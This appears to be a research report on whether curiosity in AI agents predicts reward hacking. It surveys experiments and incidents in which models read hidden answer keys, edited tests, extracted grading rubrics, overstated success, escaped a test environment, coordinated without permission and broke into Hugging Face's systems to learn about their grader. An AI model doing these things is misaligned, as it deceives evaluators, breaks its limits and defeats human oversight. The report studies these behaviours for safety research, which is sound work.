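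*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found that exploration can also have the opposite effect, helping models find loopholes in rules. In three test environments, its models learned to find an average of 70% of the loopholes the researchers were looking for. Lowering the sampling temperature during training, which makes a model's attempts less varied, reduced this to 57%. Regularising entropy made little difference.

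The contrast may arise from whether the exploit or the honest strategy is harder to find. In the grid games, the exploit was easy to find and the honest strategy was not, so wider exploration could lead an agent to the better, honest strategy. When the exploit is harder to find, as with an answer key in a subfolder, wider exploration is more likely to uncover it. A more curious agent could therefore hack less in one environment and more in another.

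A higher temperature makes an agent's actions more varied but gives the agent no reason to prefer informative ones, so this variety is not curiosity in the sense that Amayuelas and colleagues propose.

*CDE* (2025), which introduced the "curiosity" bonus for surprising responses mentioned earlier, warns that a model could hack the bonus by producing strange but wrong answers, and therefore limits it to a fraction of the ordinary reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead uses a similar signal to penalize unfamiliar answers in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. That answer may be one that exploits a flaw in the scoring. The method trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network on familiar answers. Large prediction errors then identify unfamiliar answers, and the method lowers their scores.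 The paper reports that this can reduce reward hacking. But the penalty only affects which finished answer is picked, so the paper doesn't test an agent's interest in the files around it.

Longer reasoning can also make agents look around more. In experiments by Engländer and colleagues, it more than tripled the rate at which gpt-oss-120b interacted with planted solutions. Yet *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, which tested models in eight settings, found that a larger reasoning budget only weakly increased how often they exploited a task. Training models to reason through reinforcement learning had a much clearer effect. The studies used different models and tasks, and many exploits require no new information, so this is only a hint that changes that make agents look around more may have less effect on cheating.

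### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Reward-seeking is the main alternative to curiosity as an explanation for peeking. An agent that seeks its grader's approval has good reason to look for tests and answer keys, even if it isn't curious about any other file. Højmark and colleagues test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

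The researchers instil each belief by fine-tuning the model on about 4,600 invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, that treat the belief as fact. Putting the belief in the prompt is much easier, but a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. When the researchers tried using the prompt, the models tended to side with the grader, but the size of the effect depended on where in the prompt the belief appeared.

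Changing one belief at a time would not be enough to show whom a model is trying to please. Suppose a model learns that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and then writes more of them. It could be trying to please the grader, or it could have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law preferred comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and started using comprehensions.

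The researchers therefore put the grader in conflict with someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse. A model that follows its grader will use comprehensions more in the first copy, and a model that follows users will use them more in the second. The measure is

log-odds gap = logit R(grader prefers *f*, users prefer the alternative) − logit R(users prefer *f*, grader prefers the alternative)

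where R is the share of responses with feature *f*, and logit R = ln[R / (1 − R)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds make gaps easier to compare when behaviour is already very common or very rare. A rise from 90% to 99% is only 9 percentage points, but it increases the odds elevenfold.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using the tool. The researchers compared two copies of the model. One had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. The researchers also tested two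 models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests.

| Model | Behaviour | Difference in favour of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early in training | Breaking the promise | 16 points (40% against 24%) |
| o3, late in training | Breaking the promise | 78 points (87% against 9%) |
| gpt-oss-120b, original | Using comprehensions | 33 points |
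| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack | Using comprehensions | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, original | Using comprehensions | 2 points |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack | Using comprehensions | 15 points |

In log-odds, the gap for the promise test grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. Across 14 tests of coding style, the gap also tended to grow during training when the grader was one of the two parties in conflict. It changed much less when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Later checkpoints' better absorption of documents therefore does not fully explain the o3 results, although these results come from a single training run.

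The reward-hacking models are more relevant to the cause of cheating. Redwood's training taught them to hack and they became more reward-seeking, but this does not show that reward-seeking made them hack. In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues stress that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. For example, a model might skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without thinking about its grader. However, the documents in the experiment concerned coding style and never mentioned editing tests, so the two models seem to have learned something broader than a single way to cheat.

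A model with a fairly strong tendency to side with the grader may still not peek. The original gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points, yet it left many of the solutions planted by Engländer and colleagues unopened. It may not have connected a file called "solution.sh" with its grader, or it may seek reward mainly in short coding tasks like those in the style test.

Højmark and colleagues recorded one kind of information seeking, searches for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints with a command line made such searches in about a quarter to a third of runs, more often late in training than early. An interest in the grader would explain this better than a general interest in files. But the count includes cases where the model came across a grading file during ordinary exploration and then inspected it, and the researchers did not compare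 the count with how often the checkpoints opened irrelevant files. They also caution that searching alone does not show an intention to cheat.

Other experiments support a link between hacking and attention to the grader. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) scored models on whether they predicted what their grader would accept and identified ways to exploit it. In its training environment, only models with a measurable score hacked visibly. Versions trained to follow instructions scored higher than their base models, but safety behaviour partly kept them from exploiting the grader. Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large model that the company trained on 80 environments it knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward. Reward-seeking would predict a lasting interest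 in tampering, whereas the theory of knowledge-seeking agents suggests that curiosity would not.

Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. However, a reader of their post quoted Anthropic's own assessment that the effects were "primarily superficial", mainly a reduction in stylistic habits that graders encourage.

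### Turning the method on curiosity

When asked, Højmark and colleagues said their method could also measure other traits, such as sycophancy and secret loyalties, but that they had not explored this much. Curiosity would be another candidate. Because the agent's beliefs come from training rather than the prompt, it would be less likely to recognise an economics experiment and give the textbook response.

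Suppose that an agent's working directory contains two invented types of file, ending in ".kel" and ".dov", neither of which ever helps with a task. One copy of the model learns from documents that .kel files describe unusual events, a different one in each file, while .dov files all contain the same notice. The other copy learns the reverse. Opening either file uses up one of the agent's steps. We could then define

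curiosity gap = logit P(opens .kel, if .kel files are informative) − logit P(opens .kel, if .dov files are informative)

If the agent opens .kel files 60% of the time when it believes they are informative and 20% of the time when it believes they are not, the gap is about 1.8. An agent that habitually opens everything has a gap of zero, because its beliefs about the contents don't affect whether it opens a file. A reward-seeking agent also has a gap of zero if it believes that neither type of file affects its score.

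That condition may be hard to meet. A model could infer that an informative file is probably useful, just as one of Højmark and colleagues' models inferred that OpenAI's leadership would follow European law. A gap that grew when the task became harder or its score mattered more would be a warning sign. The documents should also describe the files, not AI systems that enjoy reading them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing a model's tendency to hack, without giving examples to copy, could make the model hack more or less.

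A gap of zero would also be hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and models often failed to apply a new belief in complicated environments even when they could state it. The remedy is to test the method on models with a known disposition, as Højmark and colleagues did with one model trained to please the grader, one trained to please users and one trained to please OpenAI's leadership. On short tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three longer evaluations the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. To test the method on curiosity, researchers would need a model trained to open informative files for their own sake.

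The same technique could show whether an agent's apparent curiosity is reward-seeking. One copy of the agent would learn that graders reward agents for inspecting many files while users prefer agents that open only what they need, and the other copy would learn the reverse. If both copies followed the graders' preference, the agent would probably be reading for approval.

Measuring a curiosity gap would not show that curiosity causes cheating. To test whether it does, researchers would have to train copies of one model to have curiosity gaps of different sizes, keep their reward-seeking the same, and give them tasks with planted answers that the instructions forbid them to read.

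| Effect of making the agent more curious | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| It finds more answers but opens the same share of those it finds | Curiosity leads to cheating only by revealing opportunities |
| It opens a larger share of the answers it finds but copies no more of them | Curiosity increases peeking but not the use of answers |
| It opens a larger share and copies more of them | Curiosity makes cheating more likely even after discovery |
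| It opens more permitted files but no more forbidden ones | Curiosity does not override the rule |

Training meant to increase an agent's curiosity could also make it more independent in general, including about rules. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tried to adjust five traits of an agent separately by adding a different vector to its internal activity for each, but all five vectors shifted the same broad tendency towards independent action. One signal in the study accounted for about 80% of the variation in a behaviour, but changing the signal had no effect on that behaviour. A useful control would be a copy trained to act more independently without opening more files. If it cheated as much as the curious copy, curiosity would not be needed to explain the increase in cheating.

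A cheaper experiment could test whether training a model to hack makes it more curious, using the two models that Redwood had already trained this way. Researchers could compare their curiosity gaps with those of the original models. The training made the models more reward-seeking. If it didn't change their interest in useless files, that would be evidence that a model can learn to cheat without becoming more curious.

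## Answer-seeking recorded in evaluations and real use

Agents also look for answers that nobody planted. Evaluators and AI companies have found many examples in their own logs, with answers located on the public internet, in a project's history or inside the testing system. Nobody designed these cases as experiments, so evidence about the agent's motive has to come from what it tried first, what it wrote in its reasoning and whether it needed the answer.

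### From a handful of runs to most of them

In 2025, CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests AI models, searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the solver must find a secret string, GPT-5 solved puzzles by finding published answers three times, and o3 did so once. On SWE-Bench Verified, only o3 fixed bugs by reading a newer version of the code, on two of 498 tasks. In one run, o3 downloaded the code it was supposed to write, though it explained that the download was for "a lesson", which sounds like curiosity.

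NIST reports these successes in 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-Bench Verified logs, and describes both figures as lower bounds. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing on Cybench tried to guess the string on at least one puzzle, and none guessed correctly. A guess gives a model almost no information, so guessing is better evidence of a drive to complete the task than of curiosity.

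CAISI used AI reviewers to search its logs because there were too many to read by hand. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several models rated their confidence from 1 to 10 that a run involved cheating, and CAISI counted the runs that averaged at least 5. People then checked the successful cases. The reviewers sometimes raised false alarms, but CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports fewer of them after CAISI clarified the rules in its prompts. The original Cybench prompt had not forbidden agents to look up answers, so agents that did so broke no written rule. Going online was also a normal part of the work, mostly to install software and sometimes to read documentation.

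A more recent audit found a far higher rate. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor, which sells a coding agent, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of bugs from real projects. An AI auditor read each run without seeing whether it had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Across all runs, the model found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the project's history in 9%.

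When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the audit is right that 63% of the original successes relied on a retrieved fix, the model passed about 55% of all tasks using retrieved fixes. Since its score fell by only 14 points, it could probably have solved around three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. This estimate is rough because the auditor may have misjudged some runs and the restrictions also blocked legitimate research.

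These unnecessary lookups are only weak evidence of curiosity, because looking up a fix takes little effort. When the model found a fix on the web, it typically copied it almost word for word, which curiosity alone would not explain.

One of Jain's examples does involve something like environmental curiosity. An agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but its copy of the program was too new to have the bug. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed it, which led it to search for the fix. Engländer and colleagues want agents to notice and follow up unexpected results more often, but here doing so led to answer-peeking. Jain also reports that attempts to hack increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping, which is consistent with a drive to finish the task.

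Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it promotes its private benchmark as less vulnerable to leaks. But its own model dropped 20.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, more than Claude did. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), by researchers at two Chinese universities and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, provides some independent support. One of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points after the researchers closed the leaks.

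Some of this searching may be a habit that models learn in training, as Gui suspects. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model at the AI company Poolside whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend of reinforcement learning, with no similar gain on other benchmarks. The task files still contained the projects' later history. A sudden gain on one benchmark looks more like the discovery of a shortcut that earned reward than a general increase in curiosity.

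### Searching after honest work fails

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding obscure information on the web, and had then searched for the encrypted answer key. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failures. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the two successes came from a set of 1,266 tasks. If the failures came from the same set, the model tried this on about 1.4% of tasks.

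The model first searched the web honestly, processing around 30 million tokens across dozens of sites. According to The Decoder, it became suspicious about the question only after that search had failed. Curiosity about the benchmark could have arisen at any point, so this order of events fits better with a drive to finish the task than with curiosity. The task also required wide searching, so it is hard to say where diligence ended. Anthropic did not consider the behaviour an alignment failure.

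*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a security task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

Cases like these attract attention because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often agents search for answers. AISI also used an AI monitor to measure cheating across its ordinary security tasks, and every model it tested attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and probing the evaluation software for leaks. AISI's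 count also includes attacks on systems outside the task, so it measures rule-breaking in general and not only answer-seeking.

Opus 4.6 tried to cheat much more often on another benchmark, MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model has to recreate an entire program without seeing the original source code, and its version must match the original's output exactly on a set of tests, some of them hidden. In a May 2026 report, which Rogero quotes, METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the benchmark. The model used various elaborate methods to try to get the grading rubric out of the testing software.

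A single stable drive can't easily explain both an 80% rate on MirrorCode and a rate of perhaps 1.4% on BrowseComp. In Cursor's tests, closing the leaks lowered the same model's score by less than a point, though a small drop does not show that the model rarely looked. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that the task strongly affects how much a model searches for answers.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, although its summary gives no rate. METR believes that the prompt and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI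 had to approve the summary before publication, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model fails half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours with it counted as success. Information with such a large effect on the score would attract an agent that wanted to finish the task or satisfy its grader, whether or not it was curious.

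Asking the agents about their motives reveals little. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said their actions were allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, but in other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

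### Breaking in to learn about the grader

The largest known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through a particular flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) initially described the agents as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the benchmark, and reported that they had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database.

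Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reached a different view of the motive after working at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers to their tasks, but they wanted to know how the grader worked because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way.

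The investigators had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
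| Another agent had assigned the work, or the agents had divided it up | 25 |
| To reset the program under attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The analysis classified learning about the grader as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' runs as the main motive for about 30%. This is unusually direct evidence of reward-seeking outside an experiment designed to detect it. The agents were wrong about the grader, because OpenAI did not use one that read transcripts. The agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Their behaviour followed what they believed the grader would reward, which Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking requires.

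The numbers in the table are less certain than they look because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. For their analysis they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. The attack is therefore stronger evidence that a model will knowingly break rules to get information than some security incidents that Anthropic investigated. In those incidents, a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, but Claude had reason to believe that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

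### Information the agents could not use

In the Hugging Face records, agents also gathered information with no clear benefit for their own tasks, which is closer to a test of curiosity. The analysis found "opportunistic exploration" in 44 of the 100 agents. One agent that helped coordinate the attack hoped that the records of earlier runs might contain "novel exploration" even if every run had failed. Another decided to make something for other agents partly for its "intellectual value", in the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning. Both also mentioned helping others, so neither is a clear case of wanting information for its own sake.

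Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, or ended their runs early so that other agents could learn how the grader behaved. One still had most of its run left when the others persuaded it to stop. This resembles a willingness to sacrifice a lot for useless information, but the agents that stopped would never see the results, so curiosity, the desire to know something oneself, does not explain these sacrifices. Wijk and colleagues attribute many of them to a wish to help the group. Some of the agents also believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing.

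Other agents weighed the value of information against the risk of seeking it. One estimated that an experiment on the grader had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of making the agent fail its task, so it cancelled the experiment. This is close to a value-of-information calculation, with no sign of an extra term for curiosity. Another agent, which had organised much of the group's research, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

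The group's study of unexplained restarts looked more like scientific investigation. Agents reported each restart, suggested that memory errors were the cause, and abandoned the idea when restarts occurred without such errors. One agent then set up automatic logging that could distinguish between several remaining explanations. Amayuelas and colleagues describe this kind of work as characteristic of curiosity, since the agents collected evidence to improve their predictions. But the agents also had a practical reason to investigate, because they hoped a restart would help them cheat.

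### Cheating in ordinary coding sessions

All of these cases come from evaluations, where agents had a score to improve. Rogero also cites an August 2026 study by Transluce, a research organisation, which used AI judges to search real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring and review. In one collection of sessions, severe cases of each occurred just under 2% of the time. This suggests that agents sometimes mislead users or avoid oversight in everyday work, but neither behaviour requires looking for an answer.

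Answer-peeking is also harder to identify in everyday work, because there is usually no answer key and the user may want a published fix copied. When o3 downloaded the existing fix for "a lesson", it spoiled a test of its programming ability, but a user with the same bug might have been grateful for the fix.

Everyday sessions could contain evidence of curiosity, such as an agent reading files unrelated to its job. But a reviewer would have to establish that the agent knew the files were unrelated before it opened them.

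## Whether one measured tendency predicts another across models

We can rarely tell from a single run why an agent looked for an answer, but we might learn this by comparing many models. If the models that give up the most for useless information also hack the most, developers could use a curiosity test to spot models that are likely to cheat. But reward hacking includes reading answer keys, exploiting bugs and editing tests. A curiosity score can predict hacking in general only if models that often do one of these things also tend to do the others.

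### Whether different hacks go together

The games study by Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games with planted shortcuts. In some single-player games, a model could read a file containing the answer, exploit a bug in the game's code, or both. In two-player games, it could read or edit its opponent's instructions. The paper gives each model's hack rate for each shortcut but no correlations, so the figures below are new calculations from those rates.

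| Pair of hacks | Correlation across 12 models | 95% interval | Correlation without Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the solution and exploiting a bug | 0.01 | −0.57 to 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Reading the solution and reading the opponent's instructions | 0.18 | −0.44 to 0.68 | 0.13 |

Neither correlation is clearly different from zero, but the intervals are so wide that they rule out very little. Models that read answers might be much more or much less likely than others to exploit bugs. A study of 12 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.73 or more.

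Leaving out a single model can also change the correlation between reading hidden solutions and exploiting bugs. Grok 4.1 Fast read hidden solutions in 56% of its runs, almost twice the rate of the next model, o3. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs in only 8% of its runs, while every other model did so in at least 28%. If we leave out Gemini instead of Grok, the correlation becomes −0.13.

The hack rates are imprecise too. Each model had about 25 runs with a planted bug, five in each of five games. If every model had the same 35% chance of exploiting a bug in any run, luck alone would give the 12 rates a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, close to the observed 10.5. Most of the apparent differences between models could therefore be noise, which would hide any real correlation. Luck would matter somewhat less if some bugs were much easier to exploit than others. The data are too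 sparse to support Roth and colleagues' conclusion that a model's hacking in one setting does not predict its hacking in another.

Thaman's results suggest much more consistency. Across 13 models, the exploit rates for data processing and log investigation have a correlation of 0.96 (also calculated for this report), with an interval of about 0.87 to 0.99. The models rank in almost the same order on all four kinds of task. However, the tasks shared a scaffold, a prompt and a set of detection rules, and they offered similar shortcuts. The rates may also be less reliable than they look. The paper reports rates as low as 0.3%, but each model attempted ten six-step versions of each kind of task, so the smallest possible rate above zero is about 1.7%.

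The two studies can both be right if models are consistent in how often they use one kind of shortcut but not in which kinds they use. The terminal study by Roth and colleagues fits this explanation. Its five models ranked in the same order with no warning as with the vaguest warning, except that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 swapped places.

### Three benchmarks and four models

The terminal study also ran four of its models on two other tests of reward hacking, which define hacking differently.

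*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while an altered test requires it to reject 7. The prompts tell agents to follow the written task and, in the strictest version, to stop and report a flawed test. Any agent that passes must therefore have cheated, perhaps by editing the test, writing a special case for 7, or redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeds. Agents can read the tests openly, so they can cheat without searching for anything.

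*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) mostly uses problems that agents can solve honestly. The agent gets one of 154 hard programming problems, in a directory that also holds most of the test cases and the script that runs them. It counts as hacking if the agent builds the expected answers into its program, has the program look them up in the test file, or tampers with the tests. Reading the test file does not count, although reading a planted test file does in the terminal study.

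GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 hacked 78–100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench and at most 2% on EvilGenie. In the terminal study, they hacked in 23–45% of runs when given no warning. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate in the terminal study and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. Roth and colleagues conclude that the terminal study measures a distinct behaviour.

That may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. EvilGenie can't rank these models because their rates are all close to zero. A model that hacks 2% of the time would show no hacks in 100 runs about 13% of the time. ImpossibleBench has the opposite problem, since models near 100% have no room to differ. GLM-5.2's lower rate of 78% may reflect a real difference, but ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheating, so GLM-5.2 may have tried to cheat as often as the others and failed more often. If two rankings of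 four models were unrelated, the top model in one would still come last in the other a quarter of the time.

Rankings can also depend on what researchers count. In Gabor and colleagues' tests of companies' own coding agents, Claude Code hard-coded answers to 2.1% of the ordinary problems, compared with 0.7% for OpenAI's Codex. The rates rise to 22.8% and 1.4% if hacks also include "heuristic" solutions, which handle many of the tests without solving the general problem. On nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected some valid answers, Codex had the higher rate, with four hacks to Claude Code's three.

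Studies of AI safety tests more broadly also have mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that scores on two reward-hacking tests, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not correlate strongly across models, but that a few common factors explained much of the variation in a wide range of alignment tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) similarly concludes that 37 alignment behaviours share a general factor.

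*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how four benchmarks ranked 12 models and found no more agreement than random rankings would produce. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covered 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks claiming to measure the same thing ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not. Even if a general factor exists, it could be a poor predictor of any one kind of hack, such as reading an answer key.

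### Whether more capable models hack more

If capability affected both curiosity and hacking, it could create a correlation between them. But study results conflict on how capability affects hacking, as Rogero notes. On ImpossibleBench's bug-fixing tasks, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cursor also found more hacking in more capable models, except among GPT models. On EvilGenie, Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as their coding scores improved, and hacking showed no significant trend over time across all developers. Gabor and colleagues caution that newer models may still hack on problems harder than those in their benchmark.

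Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, report less hacking by more capable models. Their agents write large programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The measure is

reward hacking gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

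The gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It also tended to grow with program size. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap increased by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution.

Some of the gap between visible-test and hidden-test scores reflects obvious cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs. But an agent that honestly builds every feature and fails to connect them properly also has a gap. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap is close to 100% minus the hidden-test score. It therefore largely measures how well the program works, and would shrink as models improved even if their tendency to cheat stayed the same.

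In Thaman's data, the correlation between task success and exploit rate depends heavily on which models are included. It is 0.26 across all 13 models, but 0.61 without Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had high success rates and no exploits on the standard tasks. These are also new calculations, and some of the successes may have relied on exploits. The results of *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) also changed when newer models were added to the sample. The correlation between capability and the paper's measure of misalignment was −0.45 for the original 21 models, +0.54 for six newer ones and −0.16 for all 40. A correlation between curiosity and hacking could depend just as much on which models are included.

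### How a correlation could mislead

Suppose curiosity and hacking each had a correlation of 0.7 with the amount of reinforcement learning a model had received. They would then have a correlation of 0.49 with each other, even if neither affected the other. Testing more models would make this estimate more precise, but it would not remove the effect of reinforcement learning on both tendencies.

Reinforcement learning seems to increase hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of models before and after such training and found that exploit rates rose by 32% to 170%. The effect of reinforcement learning on curiosity is less clear. Ye and colleagues found that rewarding only task success made small models explore less. If that is typical, reinforcement learning could hide a real link between curiosity and hacking by reducing the first and increasing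 the second.

Capability could also work in both directions, because a more capable agent finds more files and exploits but needs them less. Reasoning effort is easier to control, since researchers can test each model at several effort levels. They cannot rely on the levels each study chose, because these can differ between models. EvilGenie, for example, used high effort for GPT-5 and medium for GPT-5.5. More reasoning does not always increase hacking. In the specification-gaming study, it reduced hacking in at least one setting for each model.

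The scaffold could affect both measures. In the terminal study, for example, most models ran in their own companies' coding programs. If one company's program encouraged its model to read widely, the model might look more curious and also find more answer keys. Gabor and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 hacked more on their nine ambiguous problems in a generic scaffold than in Claude Code, although nine problems are too few to measure the difference well.

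The gap between two models' cheating rates can change with the prompt and with the options the models are given. With the loosest prompts on one version of ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of tasks. With the strictest, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help on the bug-fixing tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate started at a similar level but fell much less.

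#### Counting the same file twice

Two scores can also correlate because both include the same act. When an agent opens a planted solution, Engländer and colleagues count it as environmental curiosity, and Roth and colleagues count it as a hack. If researchers took both scores from the same runs, the correlation would be close to 1 and would not be evidence about motives.

The problem remains if the answer key is only part of the curiosity score. Suppose curiosity is the number of files an agent opens out of five, one of which is the answer key. Even if a model's tendency to open one file had nothing to do with its tendency to open any other, and models varied equally in all five, the curiosity score would still correlate at 0.45 with opening the answer key, because the answer key is one of the five files counted. Leaving it out of the score removes this overlap.

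Using separate files is not enough if they are in the same directory, because an agent that never lists the directory will open neither. Researchers could tell every agent where both files are, or measure curiosity and hacking in different tasks.

### What trait tests have predicted so far

A curiosity test can help predict reward hacking only if its results carry over to other situations, and tests of other traits have a mixed record. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' descriptions of their own personalities were stable but did not consistently predict their behaviour. Contreras found a similar gap even with questions written for language models. The same study measured each tendency with both direct statements and short scenarios, and the two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. If a curiosity questionnaire had the same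 problem, a model could appear curious or incurious depending on the format.

Tests that observe choices may do better. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measured four tendencies, including risk aversion, on a scale from −3 to +3. One question offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The $30 option has the highest expected value, so a model can go wrong by being too cautious or too reckless. For each question, the researchers therefore estimate the range of risk aversion within which a model is likely to answer well. This approach could suit curiosity too, because an agent can read too little and miss useful documentation, or read too much and waste time.

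The estimated tendencies predicted performance on new tasks, and combining them with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. However, the researchers created the differences in tendency by prompting the models. A model told to be cautious may be cautious on two different tests because it is following the same instruction both times. The results show that the method can detect a tendency and use it to predict behaviour, but natural differences between models may be smaller and less consistent.

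Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extend the method to 28 tendencies, including openness and intrinsic motivation but not curiosity as a separate scale. They have checked the questions but have not yet used them to measure any model. For the check, a second model judged which levels of a tendency each question would suit. Its answer matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

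### A fair test

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's curiosity predicts its reward hacking. A fair test could measure curiosity with the earlier design, in which an agent can give up steps to see either a useless solution or a blank file.

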